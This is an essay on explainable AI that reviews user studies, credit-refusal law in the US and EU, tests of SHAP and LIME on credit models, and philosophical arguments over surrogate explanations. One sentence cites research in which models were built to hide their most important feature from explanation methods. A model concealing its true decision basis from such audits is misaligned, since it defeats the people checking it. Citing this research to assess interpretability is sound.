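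The same pattern appears in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), which varied whether the explanations were correct. The researchers asked 136 people to identify 12 birds each, first alone and then with an AI's answer and an explanation. The AI identified half the birds correctly. Some participants read a sentence describing the bird's features, and others saw the three training images that the AI treated as most similar.

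An explanation counted as correct if it fitted the species the AI had named, even if the AI had named the wrong one. This is different from fidelity. If a network confuses two species, pictures of the other species may accurately reflect how it works, but they would count as incorrect in the study.

With the AI, people who knew little about birds improved from about 6% to 46% accuracy when the explanations were sentences and from 8% to 43% when they were pictures. When the explanations were correct, they scored about 49% with either format, roughly what they would have scored by copying the AI every time. When the explanations were incorrect, they scored 43% with sentences and 37% with pictures.

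Experts' accuracy rose from 48% to 57% with sentences and from 46% to 55% with pictures, in both cases exceeding the AI's accuracy alone. But correct pictures could mislead them. When an expert had the right answer and the AI then gave a wrong one, the expert kept the right answer 57% of the time if the pictures were incorrect and only 29% of the time if they were correct. Three matching pictures of the wrong species evidently made the AI's mistake more persuasive. Sentences had no significant effect of this kind.

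A faithful surrogate could cause the same problem, since it gives a reason for each of the model's mistakes. The reader will catch a mistake only if the reason looks wrong.

#### Architectural styles

In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an AI's answer is right but its explanation is wrong. They assigned 160 people to four equal groups and asked them to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. The language model GPT-4o supplied the answers and explanations. All the answers were correct, but the incorrect explanations described features of another style. Participants then classified more buildings without help.

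| Support | Accuracy with support | Accuracy afterwards | Stated trust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 46.3 |
| AI's answer | 87.9% | 65.4% | 44.7 |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 48.8 |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 47.1 |

People shown incorrect explanations were significantly less accurate during the task than people shown correct ones, because they more often rejected a correct answer. They were not significantly less accurate than people who saw no explanation. Reported trust hardly varied, and even the group that received no AI support reported about as much trust as the others.

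The paper also claims that incorrect explanations impair people's ability to do the task afterwards, but in its main test, the difference in later accuracy between people who had seen correct explanations and those who had seen incorrect ones (72.5% against 63.3%) was not significant. People who had seen incorrect explanations still did better than those who had received no support. The claim relies partly on how far accuracy fell once the AI was removed, but the fall was almost identical for people who had seen the AI's answers without explanations.

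There is better evidence that incorrect explanations affected what people learned about the styles. When participants described each style in their own words, those who saw incorrect explanations scored 54.6%, significantly lower than the 62.4% scored by those who saw only the AI's answers.

Spitzer and colleagues judged explanations by whether they were right about the buildings. They did not test whether the correct explanations reflected how GPT-4o had reached its answers. Since the AI was never wrong, the experiment also can't show whether a good explanation would help people reject bad advice.

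### Fraud analysts at work

Few of these participants did such tasks for a living. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts, using real transactions from an online retailer. The retailer's random forest model scores each transaction for risk. The retailer automatically approves most low-risk transactions and declines high-risk ones, and analysts review those in between. About 15% of the transactions in the experiment were fraudulent.

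The analysts could approve each transaction, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague. They reviewed 500 transactions in each of seven conditions. In the first they saw only the transaction data, and in the second they also saw the model's score. In three others they also saw the six most important features according to LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for tree models) or TreeInterpreter. The last two conditions were placebos, in which the explanation listed random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

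The researchers judged decisions mainly by the money they cost:

percent dollar regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions / revenue that perfect decisions would have earned

They estimated that a legitimate customer's future purchases are worth three times the current one. Declining a legitimate $100 order carries a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer, so the expected loss is $50 + $30 = $80. Approving a fraudulent $100 order counts as a loss of $300, which includes longer-term costs such as attracting more fraud.

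| Information shown | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

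The score made analysts 28 seconds faster on average. The times include ten minutes for each escalated transaction, and fewer escalations account for about 22 of the 28 seconds. Explanations did not significantly improve any measure over the score alone. TreeSHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by about 14. The placebos led to similar financial results.

The analysts nevertheless felt the real explanations helped. They said they were sure of their decision more often than with the score alone, by over ten percentage points, and they rated the information more highly. Random and irrelevant features did not have this effect, so the analysts could tell real explanations from placebos, even though the real ones did not improve their decisions.

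LIME had the highest accuracy but also the greatest loss of revenue, so accuracy can be misleading here. Approving every transaction would have been about 85% accurate, better than any condition in the table, but would have caught no fraud.

Each condition in the experiment contained only about 75 fraudulent transactions, so the apparent fall in fraud caught could be due to chance, and the data can't rule out a real loss or a modest benefit. The analysts went through the conditions in sequence and saw TreeSHAP before any other explanation, so some of the delay may have come from learning to read it. The experiment did not measure fidelity, but TreeSHAP calculates exact Shapley values for tree models. Poor approximation therefore probably doesn't explain why it failed to help, although the analysts saw only six features.

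#### Why an earlier study found a benefit

In 2021, Jesus and colleagues tested the same three explanation methods with the same analysts and retailer, and reported that explanations significantly improved accuracy. Their design was simpler. They selected transactions so that half were fraudulent, treated every mistake as equally costly, and did not let analysts escalate. They also used no placebos and fewer transactions per condition.

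Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that these simplifications made the explanations look more useful than they were. They changed everything at once, so their results can't show which change mattered most. The new financial measure can't fully explain the different result, because explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy in the new study either.

They also criticise an experiment with five anaesthetists, which compared an AI's explained warnings with no AI. This comparison can't separate the value of the explanation from the value of the prediction. The fraud study would have had the same problem without its score-only condition. Compared with the data alone, TreeSHAP made analysts 12 seconds faster and five points more accurate, but the score alone improved both at least as much.

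In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for explanations that showed how the highlighted features compared with past decisions, and for an interface that used them to make the relevant data more prominent. They also pointed out that they normally learn from feedback on their decisions, which the experiment did not give them.

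## Evidence from lending and law

The fraud analysts could do their work without an explanation, but people who are denied a loan in the United States or the European Union often have a legal right to one. The law also sets conditions on what the explanation must contain.

Suppose an applicant to the lender in the running example has a high income, high debt and no guarantor. The lender's model and the income-and-debt surrogate both reject her, so she counts as a match in the agreement rate. The surrogate's reason, her high debt, is also true. But she would also have got the loan with a guarantor, which the surrogate leaves out.

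### Reasons for refusal in US law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these to be the principal ones. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, sets out the details in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*:

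- The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that it was too short.
- No fixed number of reasons applies, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

A lender may choose as reasons the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who barely passed, or below the average of all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar.

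These rules require much less than a faithful account of the whole model. But they apply to each refusal separately, so a high average agreement rate presumably wouldn't excuse giving an applicant the wrong reason.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A footnote covers explanation methods applied after the fact, which would include surrogates. It states that because such methods only approximate the model, lenders "must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations", which may be impossible for less interpretable models. The circular does not specify a validation method or a minimum score.

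The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with more than 50 other guidance documents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives general reasons, such as reducing compliance burdens and scaling back enforcement, and doesn't say that this circular misread the law. It adds that the withdrawals are "not necessarily final". The *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both this circular and a later one, which said that lenders using AI may not rely on the reasons printed on the CFPB's sample forms if those reasons are inaccurate.

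The regulation itself still applies. *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, describes three main changes that took effect on 21 July 2026. They concern unintentional discrimination, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes, not the duty to give reasons. A lender therefore no longer has federal guidance telling it to validate a surrogate, but it must still give accurate reasons. Checking a surrogate's reasons against the model seems to be the only way for a lender to know that they are accurate.

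States can require more. Colorado's amended AI law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The refused applicant should be able to learn from this data that the lender considers guarantors, but not that having one would have been enough to get the loan.

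### Explanation tools tested on credit models

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), Blattner and Spiess, then at Stanford, worked with the nonprofit research organisation FinRegLab to test whether software can find the reasons US lenders must give when they refuse credit. They used records from a national credit bureau to train four models to predict credit card default. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 features each, and a larger neural network and an XGBoost model used 652.

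The team then took 3,000 applicants with a predicted default risk above 10%, treated them as refused, and asked for four reasons for each refusal. Five companies supplied reasons from their own tools, and the researchers added four open-source ones. Six of the nine tools used SHAP and three used LIME, so only those three relied on surrogates.

Blattner and Spiess define fidelity as the ability to reliably identify the features that are relevant to a model's prediction. That is closer to internal fidelity than to the agreement rate. They tested it in two ways:

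- In the *nearest-neighbour test*, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named features. If those features explain the refusal, the model should usually refuse the neighbour too.
- In the *perturbation test*, they improved the four features and checked how far the predicted risk fell, and whether the model would now approve the applicant.

The table compares the LIME tools with the four SHAP tools that chose the features contributing most towards refusal. A good tool scores low on the first test and high on the second.

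| Tools | Neighbours approved, complex models | Approved after changes, complex models | Neighbours approved, logistic regression | Approved after changes, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP (four tools) | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME (three tools) | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random features | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

LIME's reasons were only slightly better than random ones for the complex models, but they were much better than random for logistic regression, where they also beat SHAP's on the perturbation test. This is expected because LIME's surrogates are linear.

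LIME's poor result may have arisen partly because two of the three LIME tools ranked features by the size of their effect and ignored its direction. The two SHAP tools missing from the table did the same. Compared with the average applicant, the refused applicant has Shapley values for approval of −0.36 for high debt, −0.08 for having no guarantor and +0.12 for high income. A tool that ignored the signs and listed two reasons for her refusal would give her high debt and her high income, although her income counted in her favour.

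On the complex models, about 19% of neighbours were approved for the two SHAP tools that ignored direction in their ranking, compared with 4% for the other four. The ranking can't be LIME's only problem, though, because one of the three LIME tools did take direction into account, and all three scored at least 20%.

#### How far the tools agreed

If two lenders used the same model but different explanation tools, an applicant could get quite different letters. On the complex models, two of the better SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 of their four reasons, and two LIME tools shared only 0.3. For logistic regression, the averages were 2.4 and 1.1.

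Many of the disagreements were between similar features, such as two measures of late payment. When Blattner and Spiess grouped the features into 14 broader categories, like those in real refusal letters, the overlap on complex models rose to 2.3 reasons for the SHAP tools and 1.5 for LIME. Some of that increase is expected by chance, because two lists drawn from fewer categories are more likely to match. The study does not report how much overlap chance alone would produce with the grouped features.

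#### Whether the reasons would help applicants

The four reasons given by even the best tool rarely showed applicants how to get approved. On the complex models, improving all four features got at most 15% of applicants approved. With hundreds of features, each one has little influence. The test also changed only those four features, whereas someone who pays off a credit card improves several related measures at once.

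The researchers therefore gave the companies a second task: finding changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For XGBoost, one tool succeeded for 98% of applicants, but it proposed 235 changes per person. The other three proposed about four changes each and succeeded for roughly 15%. Logistic regression was easier, and one tool got everyone approved with four changes, but about half of those changes were larger than any the researchers had observed over a year.

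The reasons given for a refusal also often differed from the changes suggested for getting approved. On the complex models, a typical applicant's four reasons shared only one feature with the suggested changes, and for more than a third of applicants they shared none. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, since applicants cannot undo a past default.

Blattner and Spiess drew their sample from everyone the model would refuse, including many people far from the threshold, so the results may be too pessimistic for applicants who narrowly missed out. Their models were also less refined than the ones lenders use. Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so the tests can rank the tools but can't show that any of them found the right reasons. The credit bureau required the team to hide some feature names, so the study couldn't test the wording that applicants would read.

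### What EU law requires

The EU's main data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, and she wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result.

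The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data. The explanation has to let her understand which of her data the company used and how, even if the system is complex.

Neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The right exists so that people can check and challenge the decision, which they can't do if they don't understand the explanation. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how much different data about them would have changed the result.

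If a company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

The ruling covers decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

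Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation, even for decisions that aren't fully automated. The Act classes most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. When a lender bases a decision on a high-risk system, an adversely affected person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

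Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal left the date for Article 86 unchanged but would postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk. One could therefore argue that the right would have no practical effect until those rules apply, and the August date is worth checking against the latest amendments.

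### The refused applicant's letter

Neither Regulation B nor the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment mentions surrogate models, so how they apply to the refused applicant has to be inferred.

In the United States, a letter based on the surrogate would give her debt as the reason. This reason is accurate because the lender did use her debt. But the letter is not complete enough if the missing guarantor was also a principal reason, and the two obvious tests for that give different answers.

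The first is a rough version of the comparison that the CFPB accepts. Among approved applicants, 85% have low debt and 31% have a guarantor. Among all applicants, the figures are 50% and 10%. The applicant has neither, so debt ranks first by a wide margin whichever group the lender compares her with. Most applicants in both groups have no guarantor, so lacking one hardly sets her apart.

The second test is whether changing a factor would have changed the decision. The two factors are equal on this test, because the lender would have approved her if she had either low debt or a guarantor. The regulation doesn't define principal reasons this way, so a letter that mentions only debt may well be lawful. But the circular, citing a Senate report, noted that one purpose of giving reasons is to help people improve their credit status, which favours mentioning both. A letter with room for four reasons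 could include both, but a lender that takes its reasons from the surrogate would never find the second.

The surrogate looks weaker under the EU judgment because it considers only income and debt, while the lender's procedure also checks whether the applicant has a guarantor. An applicant who reads the surrogate would not learn that the lender used this information about her. She would be right to conclude that lower debt would have changed the result, but she might wrongly assume that nothing else would have. The judgment does not rule out simplification or any particular technique, so a court could still accept a surrogate as a way of presenting an explanation, though it would probably want the guarantor rule added.

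FinRegLab's nearest-neighbour test would give the surrogate's reason a fairly good score despite the omission. Among other applicants with a high income and high debt, the lender approves only the 10% who have a guarantor, compared with 32.5% of all applicants. The score would be even better if guarantors were rarer.

This lender can run its own model on all eight combinations of the three traits and tell the applicant about both routes to approval. But with 652 features, even if each had only one alternative value, there would be about 7.5 billion ways to change four of them. A surrogate could suggest which changes to try, and the lender could then confirm each one on the real model. That would catch a false reason but miss any route to approval that the surrogate hadn't suggested.

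## Arguments over whether an approximation can explain

The income-and-debt surrogate gives the refused applicant a true reason, her high debt, but leaves out another route to approval. Some computer scientists and philosophers would still accept the surrogate as a rough explanation, while others deny that it explains the lender's model at all.

### Rudin's argument against surrogates

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues roughly as follows:

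1. If a surrogate matched the task model perfectly, people could use the surrogate and would not need the task model.
2. If it doesn't match perfectly, it is wrong about some inputs.
3. When the stakes are high, nobody can rely on an explanation that may be wrong about the case at hand.
4. Interpretable models, which people can read directly, usually predict just as well.
5. Developers should therefore use an interpretable model from the start.

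The claim that a perfect surrogate makes the task model unnecessary holds for a readable global surrogate whose reader controls the decision. It fails for local surrogates. If a lender's model approves every applicant with a guarantor, "approve" is a perfect surrogate for those applicants, but the lender could not use it for everyone. The claim also fails for outsiders, such as a regulator, who would still need a perfect surrogate to understand the model the lender was using.

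#### From "wrong somewhere" to "unreliable here"

Rudin argues that if a surrogate agrees with the task model 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, so people can trust neither the explanations nor the task model. This assumes that nobody can tell which explanations are wrong, but often someone can. For example, the income-and-debt surrogate is always right about applicants without a guarantor. Even a lender who didn't know this could run both models on an applicant and discard the explanation if the outputs differed.

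Rudin also argues that a surrogate could match a model's predictions closely and still give a false reason for them, which that check would not catch. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the linear model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlations with age and criminal history. She suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

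Checking one applicant also doesn't show what the task model would do if her circumstances changed. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study what a local explanation reveals about other inputs. They start with the models that a person thinks possible and that give the known output for the explained input, then keep only those that would also produce the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if, on some random samples of inputs, the remaining models allow fewer patterns of decisions than the original set did.

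Gradients, which show how the output changes right at the explained input, are provably uninformative if the task model could be any smooth function. SHAP values and anchors are provably uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any size. All of these explanations become informative if the person reading them knows that the model is simple enough.

Suppose an applicant has a score of 0.40, needs 0.50, and learns that at her current debt level her score rises at a rate of 0.02 per $1,000 repaid. If the model could be any smooth function, she cannot be certain what her score would be after she repays $10,000. If she also knows that this rate changes by at most 0.001 per $1,000 repaid, her new score must be between 0.55 and 0.65, so she can count on approval.

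The theorem partly supports Rudin's warning. Günther and colleagues count an explanation as informative only if it rules something out. An anchor with 95% precision doesn't rule out any pattern of decisions for a handful of other applicants, since they could all be exceptions, but it does make the same decision very likely for a random applicant covered by the rule. The knowledge that makes explanations informative also need not come from a readable model, since a large neural network can have a proven limit on how fast its output changes.

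Rudin's argument also depends on how much error is acceptable when the stakes are high. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that in high-stakes decisions even one false positive or false negative could be too many. Taken literally, that standard would rule out interpretable models too, because they also make mistakes. A fairer test compares the harm from wrong explanations with the harm from whatever would replace them.

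#### Whether interpretable models predict as well

Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules that predicts rearrest from age, sex and number of past offences. Its error rates on data from Broward County, Florida, were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. But by her own account, COMPAS is not a machine learning model, and people could probably read it if its owner published it. The comparison is a good argument against secrecy, but it doesn't show that three rules can match a complex learned model.

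Her work on predicting power failures in New York City is more relevant. The algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1% in performance, and the team gained more from reading the results and correcting the data.

Newer results on tabular data also mostly support her. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an interpretable model scored 0.8430 on a test with 88,413 people, and the best complex model scored 0.8440. But the interpretable neural network in *XNNTab* (2025), which beat other interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested, was slightly less accurate than XGBoost on three of them.

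Rudin's claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features. For images, she says only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that interpretable models can't handle many real problems adequately. It cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if nobody can interpret it.

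*No silver bullet* adds that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition. Using a model that developers call interpretable removes the gap between explanation and model, but the model can still confuse its readers, as even a small decision tree did in Xuan's experiment.

Rudin's policy proposals avoid most of these difficulties. She suggests forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Neither proposal depends on interpretable models always being as accurate as black boxes. Where they are, the case for using one is strong even if surrogates are quite reliable, because explaining a black box with a surrogate would add a risk of error for no gain in accuracy.

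### Surrogates as idealizations

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends surrogates against what he calls the rationalization objection, which he finds in Rudin's work and elsewhere. In its strongest form, he thinks, it runs:

1. A surrogate computes a different function from the task model.
2. It doesn't match the task model's outputs perfectly.
3. An explanation with both of these defects probably doesn't provide significant understanding.
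4. Surrogates therefore don't provide significant understanding.

Fleisher accepts that surrogates have both defects but denies that they prevent understanding, because good scientific models have them too. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as if they didn't interact, and its predictions are slightly off, but students who learn it still come to understand something about gases. A model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions are far from true, but they help biologists see how sharing can be beneficial in the long run.

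Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods *idealizations*. For Fleisher, a person understands why something happened if they accept an explanation containing information about its causes and can put that information to use. An explanation can meet this standard and still be false in other respects. He lists three benefits that help to distinguish an idealization from a mere mistake, and argues that LIME has all three:

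- *Simplification:* LIME replaces a network too complex to follow with a weighted sum that a person could calculate on paper.
- *Flagging:* It sets the weights of unimportant features to zero, which tells the reader that they make no relevant difference.
- *Focus:* It looks only at inputs similar to the explained one, because an applicant can more easily make small changes than large ones.

The comparison with science is weakest for flagging. According to Fleisher, flagging works because a competent user immediately sees that the false value can't be meant literally. A physicist sees this in a model where molecules don't interact, because she knows that they do. But a loan applicant whose list of reasons omits guarantors can't tell whether guarantors are irrelevant or the surrogate is wrong about them.

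Developers are better placed than many scientists to test whether an omitted feature matters. They can run the task model on thousands of new inputs, whereas a biologist can't rerun the evolution of bats.

Fleisher concedes that different explanation methods often disagree about which features matter and that some are easy to manipulate, so successful uses may currently be rare. He concludes only that surrogates can provide understanding in principle. This answers the claim that they never could, but it doesn't give a doctor or lender a reason to trust a particular surrogate.

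Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, offer more practical support. They point out that people rely on human experts whose explanations often don't describe how they reached their judgments. They also cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when the AI highlighted parts of the X-ray. The study shows that such explanations can improve decisions, but it is weaker evidence that they describe the AI correctly, because a highlight can help a radiologist just by drawing attention to the right spot.

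*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) therefore recommends testing such explanations and limiting their use instead of abandoning them. This requires a way to tell good idealizations from bad ones.

### When an idealization deceives

Sullivan (2024) proposes such a test in *SIDEs*, short for "Separating Idealization from Deceptive 'Explanations'". She compares the ideal gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution from RIVM, the Dutch health institute. To save computation, the 2021 nitrogen model assumed that road pollution spread only 5 km, while farm pollution could travel much further. RIVM later removed the limit because it shifted too much of the blame from roads to farms.

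Both models contain deliberate falsehoods. The gas law ignores interactions between molecules, which are irrelevant to its purpose. At low pressure and high temperature, they hardly affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature, and physicists can confirm this by adding terms for the interactions and seeing that the answer barely changes. The nitrogen model misrepresented how far pollution travels from a road. That distance makes a large difference to how much of the pollution comes from roads, so the model distorted part of what people were using it to find out.

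Sullivan turns this contrast into questions about an explanation method:

- What is the explanation for, and is that purpose appropriate in the setting?
- What kind of idealization does the method use, and does that kind suit the purpose?
- What standard should the idealization meet, and does the method pass a test of it?
- Do the people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and limits?

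An idealization succeeds only if it does well on all of these and the answers fit together. For LIME, the purpose is already unclear. Its developers wanted to help users decide whether to trust a model, but some users need to understand why a model makes its predictions before they trust it, while others just want assurance that it works.

If the purpose is to show why a model made a decision, Sullivan thinks the most natural kind of idealization is the minimalist one, which may distort only features that make no difference. She considers three ways to test it:

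- The *map* rule requires the surrogate and the task model to give the same output for every input.
- The *elimination* rule requires that removing any features the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the task model's decision unchanged.
- The *prob* rule requires another rule to hold with at least some chosen probability.

The choice of rule matters for the refused applicant with a high income, high debt and no guarantor. Suppose LIME makes copies of her by varying these three traits, and halves a copy's weight for each trait changed. A surrogate limited to one feature uses the missing guarantor, and one allowed two features also uses her high debt. If the developer applies both surrogates to all applicants with a cut-off of 0.5, each agrees with the lender on 77.5% of them, so both fail the map rule by the same margin.

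The one-feature explanation fails the elimination rule because it leaves out the applicant's debt, and the lender would approve her if her debt were low. The two-feature explanation passes because it leaves out only her income, and lowering that would not change the refusal. The result depends on what "removing" a feature means. If the developer always replaced a removed feature with its least favourable value, her debt would stay high and both explanations would pass.

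Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP probably distort features that do make a difference. She cites a study in which the best method approached only 85% agreement with the task model and LIME often scored lower. In another, researchers built models that hid their most important feature from both methods.

This evidence is not decisive. Even the ideal gas law would fail a rule requiring an exact match everywhere, and a method that can be fooled deliberately may still work on ordinary models. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested elimination itself. Blattner and Spiess's nearest-neighbour test comes close. In that test, LIME did much worse than the better SHAP tools on complex credit models, which supports Sullivan's verdict on LIME more than her verdict on SHAP.

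Sullivan also criticises Fleisher for showing that LIME aims at a minimalist idealization but not checking whether it achieves one. She proposes using several imperfect methods together, as chemists use incompatible models of chemical bonds for different purposes. This could help an engineer who is auditing a model but, as Sullivan acknowledges, an applicant who received three conflicting explanations would probably be more confused.

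### The value of an explanation for a decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, judge an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision. To calculate the improvement, an evaluator lists the possible states of the world, their probabilities, the available actions, and a number (the utility) for how good the result of each action is in each state.

In their example, a doctor decides whether to give a patient a biopsy. A biopsy has a utility of 1 if it finds disease and 0 if it is unnecessary, while doing no biopsy has a fixed utility in between, here 0.5. Suppose 40% of patients have the disease and half of all patients show a certain sign on their scan. Of those with the sign, 70% have the disease, compared with 10% of those without it.

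| Decision-maker | Who gets a biopsy | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal agent who knows only the 40% | Nobody | 0.50 |
| Doctor without an explanation | Half of the patients with the sign | 0.55 |
| Doctor with an explanation | 80% of the patients with the sign | 0.58 |
| Ideal agent who sees every scan | All patients with the sign | 0.60 |

For example, the doctor with an explanation gives 40% of patients a biopsy, with an average utility of 0.7, and gives the other 60% no biopsy, with an average utility of 0.5. The average utility across all patients is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.58.

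Guo and colleagues calculate three values from such figures:

- The *theoretic value* is the most that anyone could gain from using the information about each patient perfectly: 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10.
- The *human-complementary value* is the part of this that the doctor's own decisions don't already capture: 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05.
- The *behavioural value* is the improvement the explanation actually causes: 0.58 − 0.55 = 0.03.

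The explanation in this example therefore achieves three fifths of the improvement that was still possible. If the human-complementary value had been close to zero, the evaluator could have predicted before running any experiment that explanations would hardly help.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation can't help an ideal agent who already has the patient's data and the AI's prediction. The explanation is calculated from these, so it contains nothing new about the patient. It can help only people who don't make full use of that information.

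The proof doesn't apply to someone asking about the AI model itself. LIME's explanation depends on the model's outputs for altered inputs, and a loan applicant has never seen those outputs. So even a perfectly rational applicant could learn something new about the lender's model from the explanation.

None of the three formulas includes fidelity. Citing the philosopher Andrés Páez, Guo and colleagues state that properties such as faithfulness are neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to improve understanding. The claim that faithfulness is not sufficient has strong support, since people in several experiments failed to learn from perfectly faithful explanations.

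The evidence that faithfulness isn't necessary concerns decisions more than understanding. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlights based on the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13). Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10), though this can't have taught anyone how the AI works. If understanding an AI means having true beliefs about it, an unfaithful explanation may produce some true beliefs by luck or by a useful simplification, but one completely unrelated to the AI can't do so reliably.

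### False reasons that help on average

An explanation can improve decisions on average and still wrong someone who receives it. The lender's refused applicants all lack a guarantor and fall into three equal groups: high income and high debt, low income and low debt, and low income and high debt. Suppose the lender sends them all the same letter, blaming high debt.

The high-income group repays its debt and gets loans, which is worth 1 to each person. The other two groups waste some effort following the advice, which is worth −0.2 to each person. Compared with sending no reason, the letter has an average value of (1 − 0.2 − 0.2) / 3 = 0.2. But a third of the recipients have low debt, so the reason they received is false.

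The objection to judging the letter by its average value is that a lender owes each refused applicant the true reasons for her treatment, and that benefiting others does not fulfill this duty. US credit rules also require accurate reasons for each refusal. Fleisher defends idealizations but agrees that the reason must be true when an explanation serves to justify a decision to the person affected. If a lender cites low income but decided on some other basis, it has failed to respect the applicant's right to an explanation.

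A defender of the decision-theoretic view can include the wrong of sending a false letter in the calculation. If each false letter counts as a loss of more than 0.6, the average value of the lender's letter becomes negative. This works for someone who thinks truthfulness can be traded off against other benefits, but someone who thinks it is a duty will rule out false explanations first and then choose the most useful of the rest.

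The two approaches often lead to the same letter. This lender could truthfully tell the high-income group about debt and everyone about guarantors, which would probably also help more people get a loan. The approaches conflict when the true reasons are too complicated for applicants to use and a simple falsehood would help more of them.

### Disagreements about facts and about purposes

Experiments could settle much of the dispute between Rudin and the defenders of surrogates. For any task, developers can measure how much accuracy an interpretable model would lose, how often the features a surrogate leaves out would change a decision, and whether people decide better with the surrogate than without it. A regulator could require these measurements without taking a side in the philosophical debate.

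People who accept the same measurements of a surrogate can still disagree about whether it is a good explanation, because they need it for different things. The income-and-debt surrogate, for example, is wrong only about some people with guarantors. An investor who wants a rough forecast of who will get loans may find it good enough. An auditor comparing groups with different numbers of guarantors can't use it, because it leaves out the difference in how the lender treats them. The refused applicant needs to know about guarantors even though the surrogate predicts her refusal correctly.

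A lender might justify giving one applicant a false reason on the grounds that the same letter helps other applicants. Measurement can't settle whether this is acceptable, because the answer depends on whether explanations are tools for getting better results or something a decision-maker owes to each person affected.
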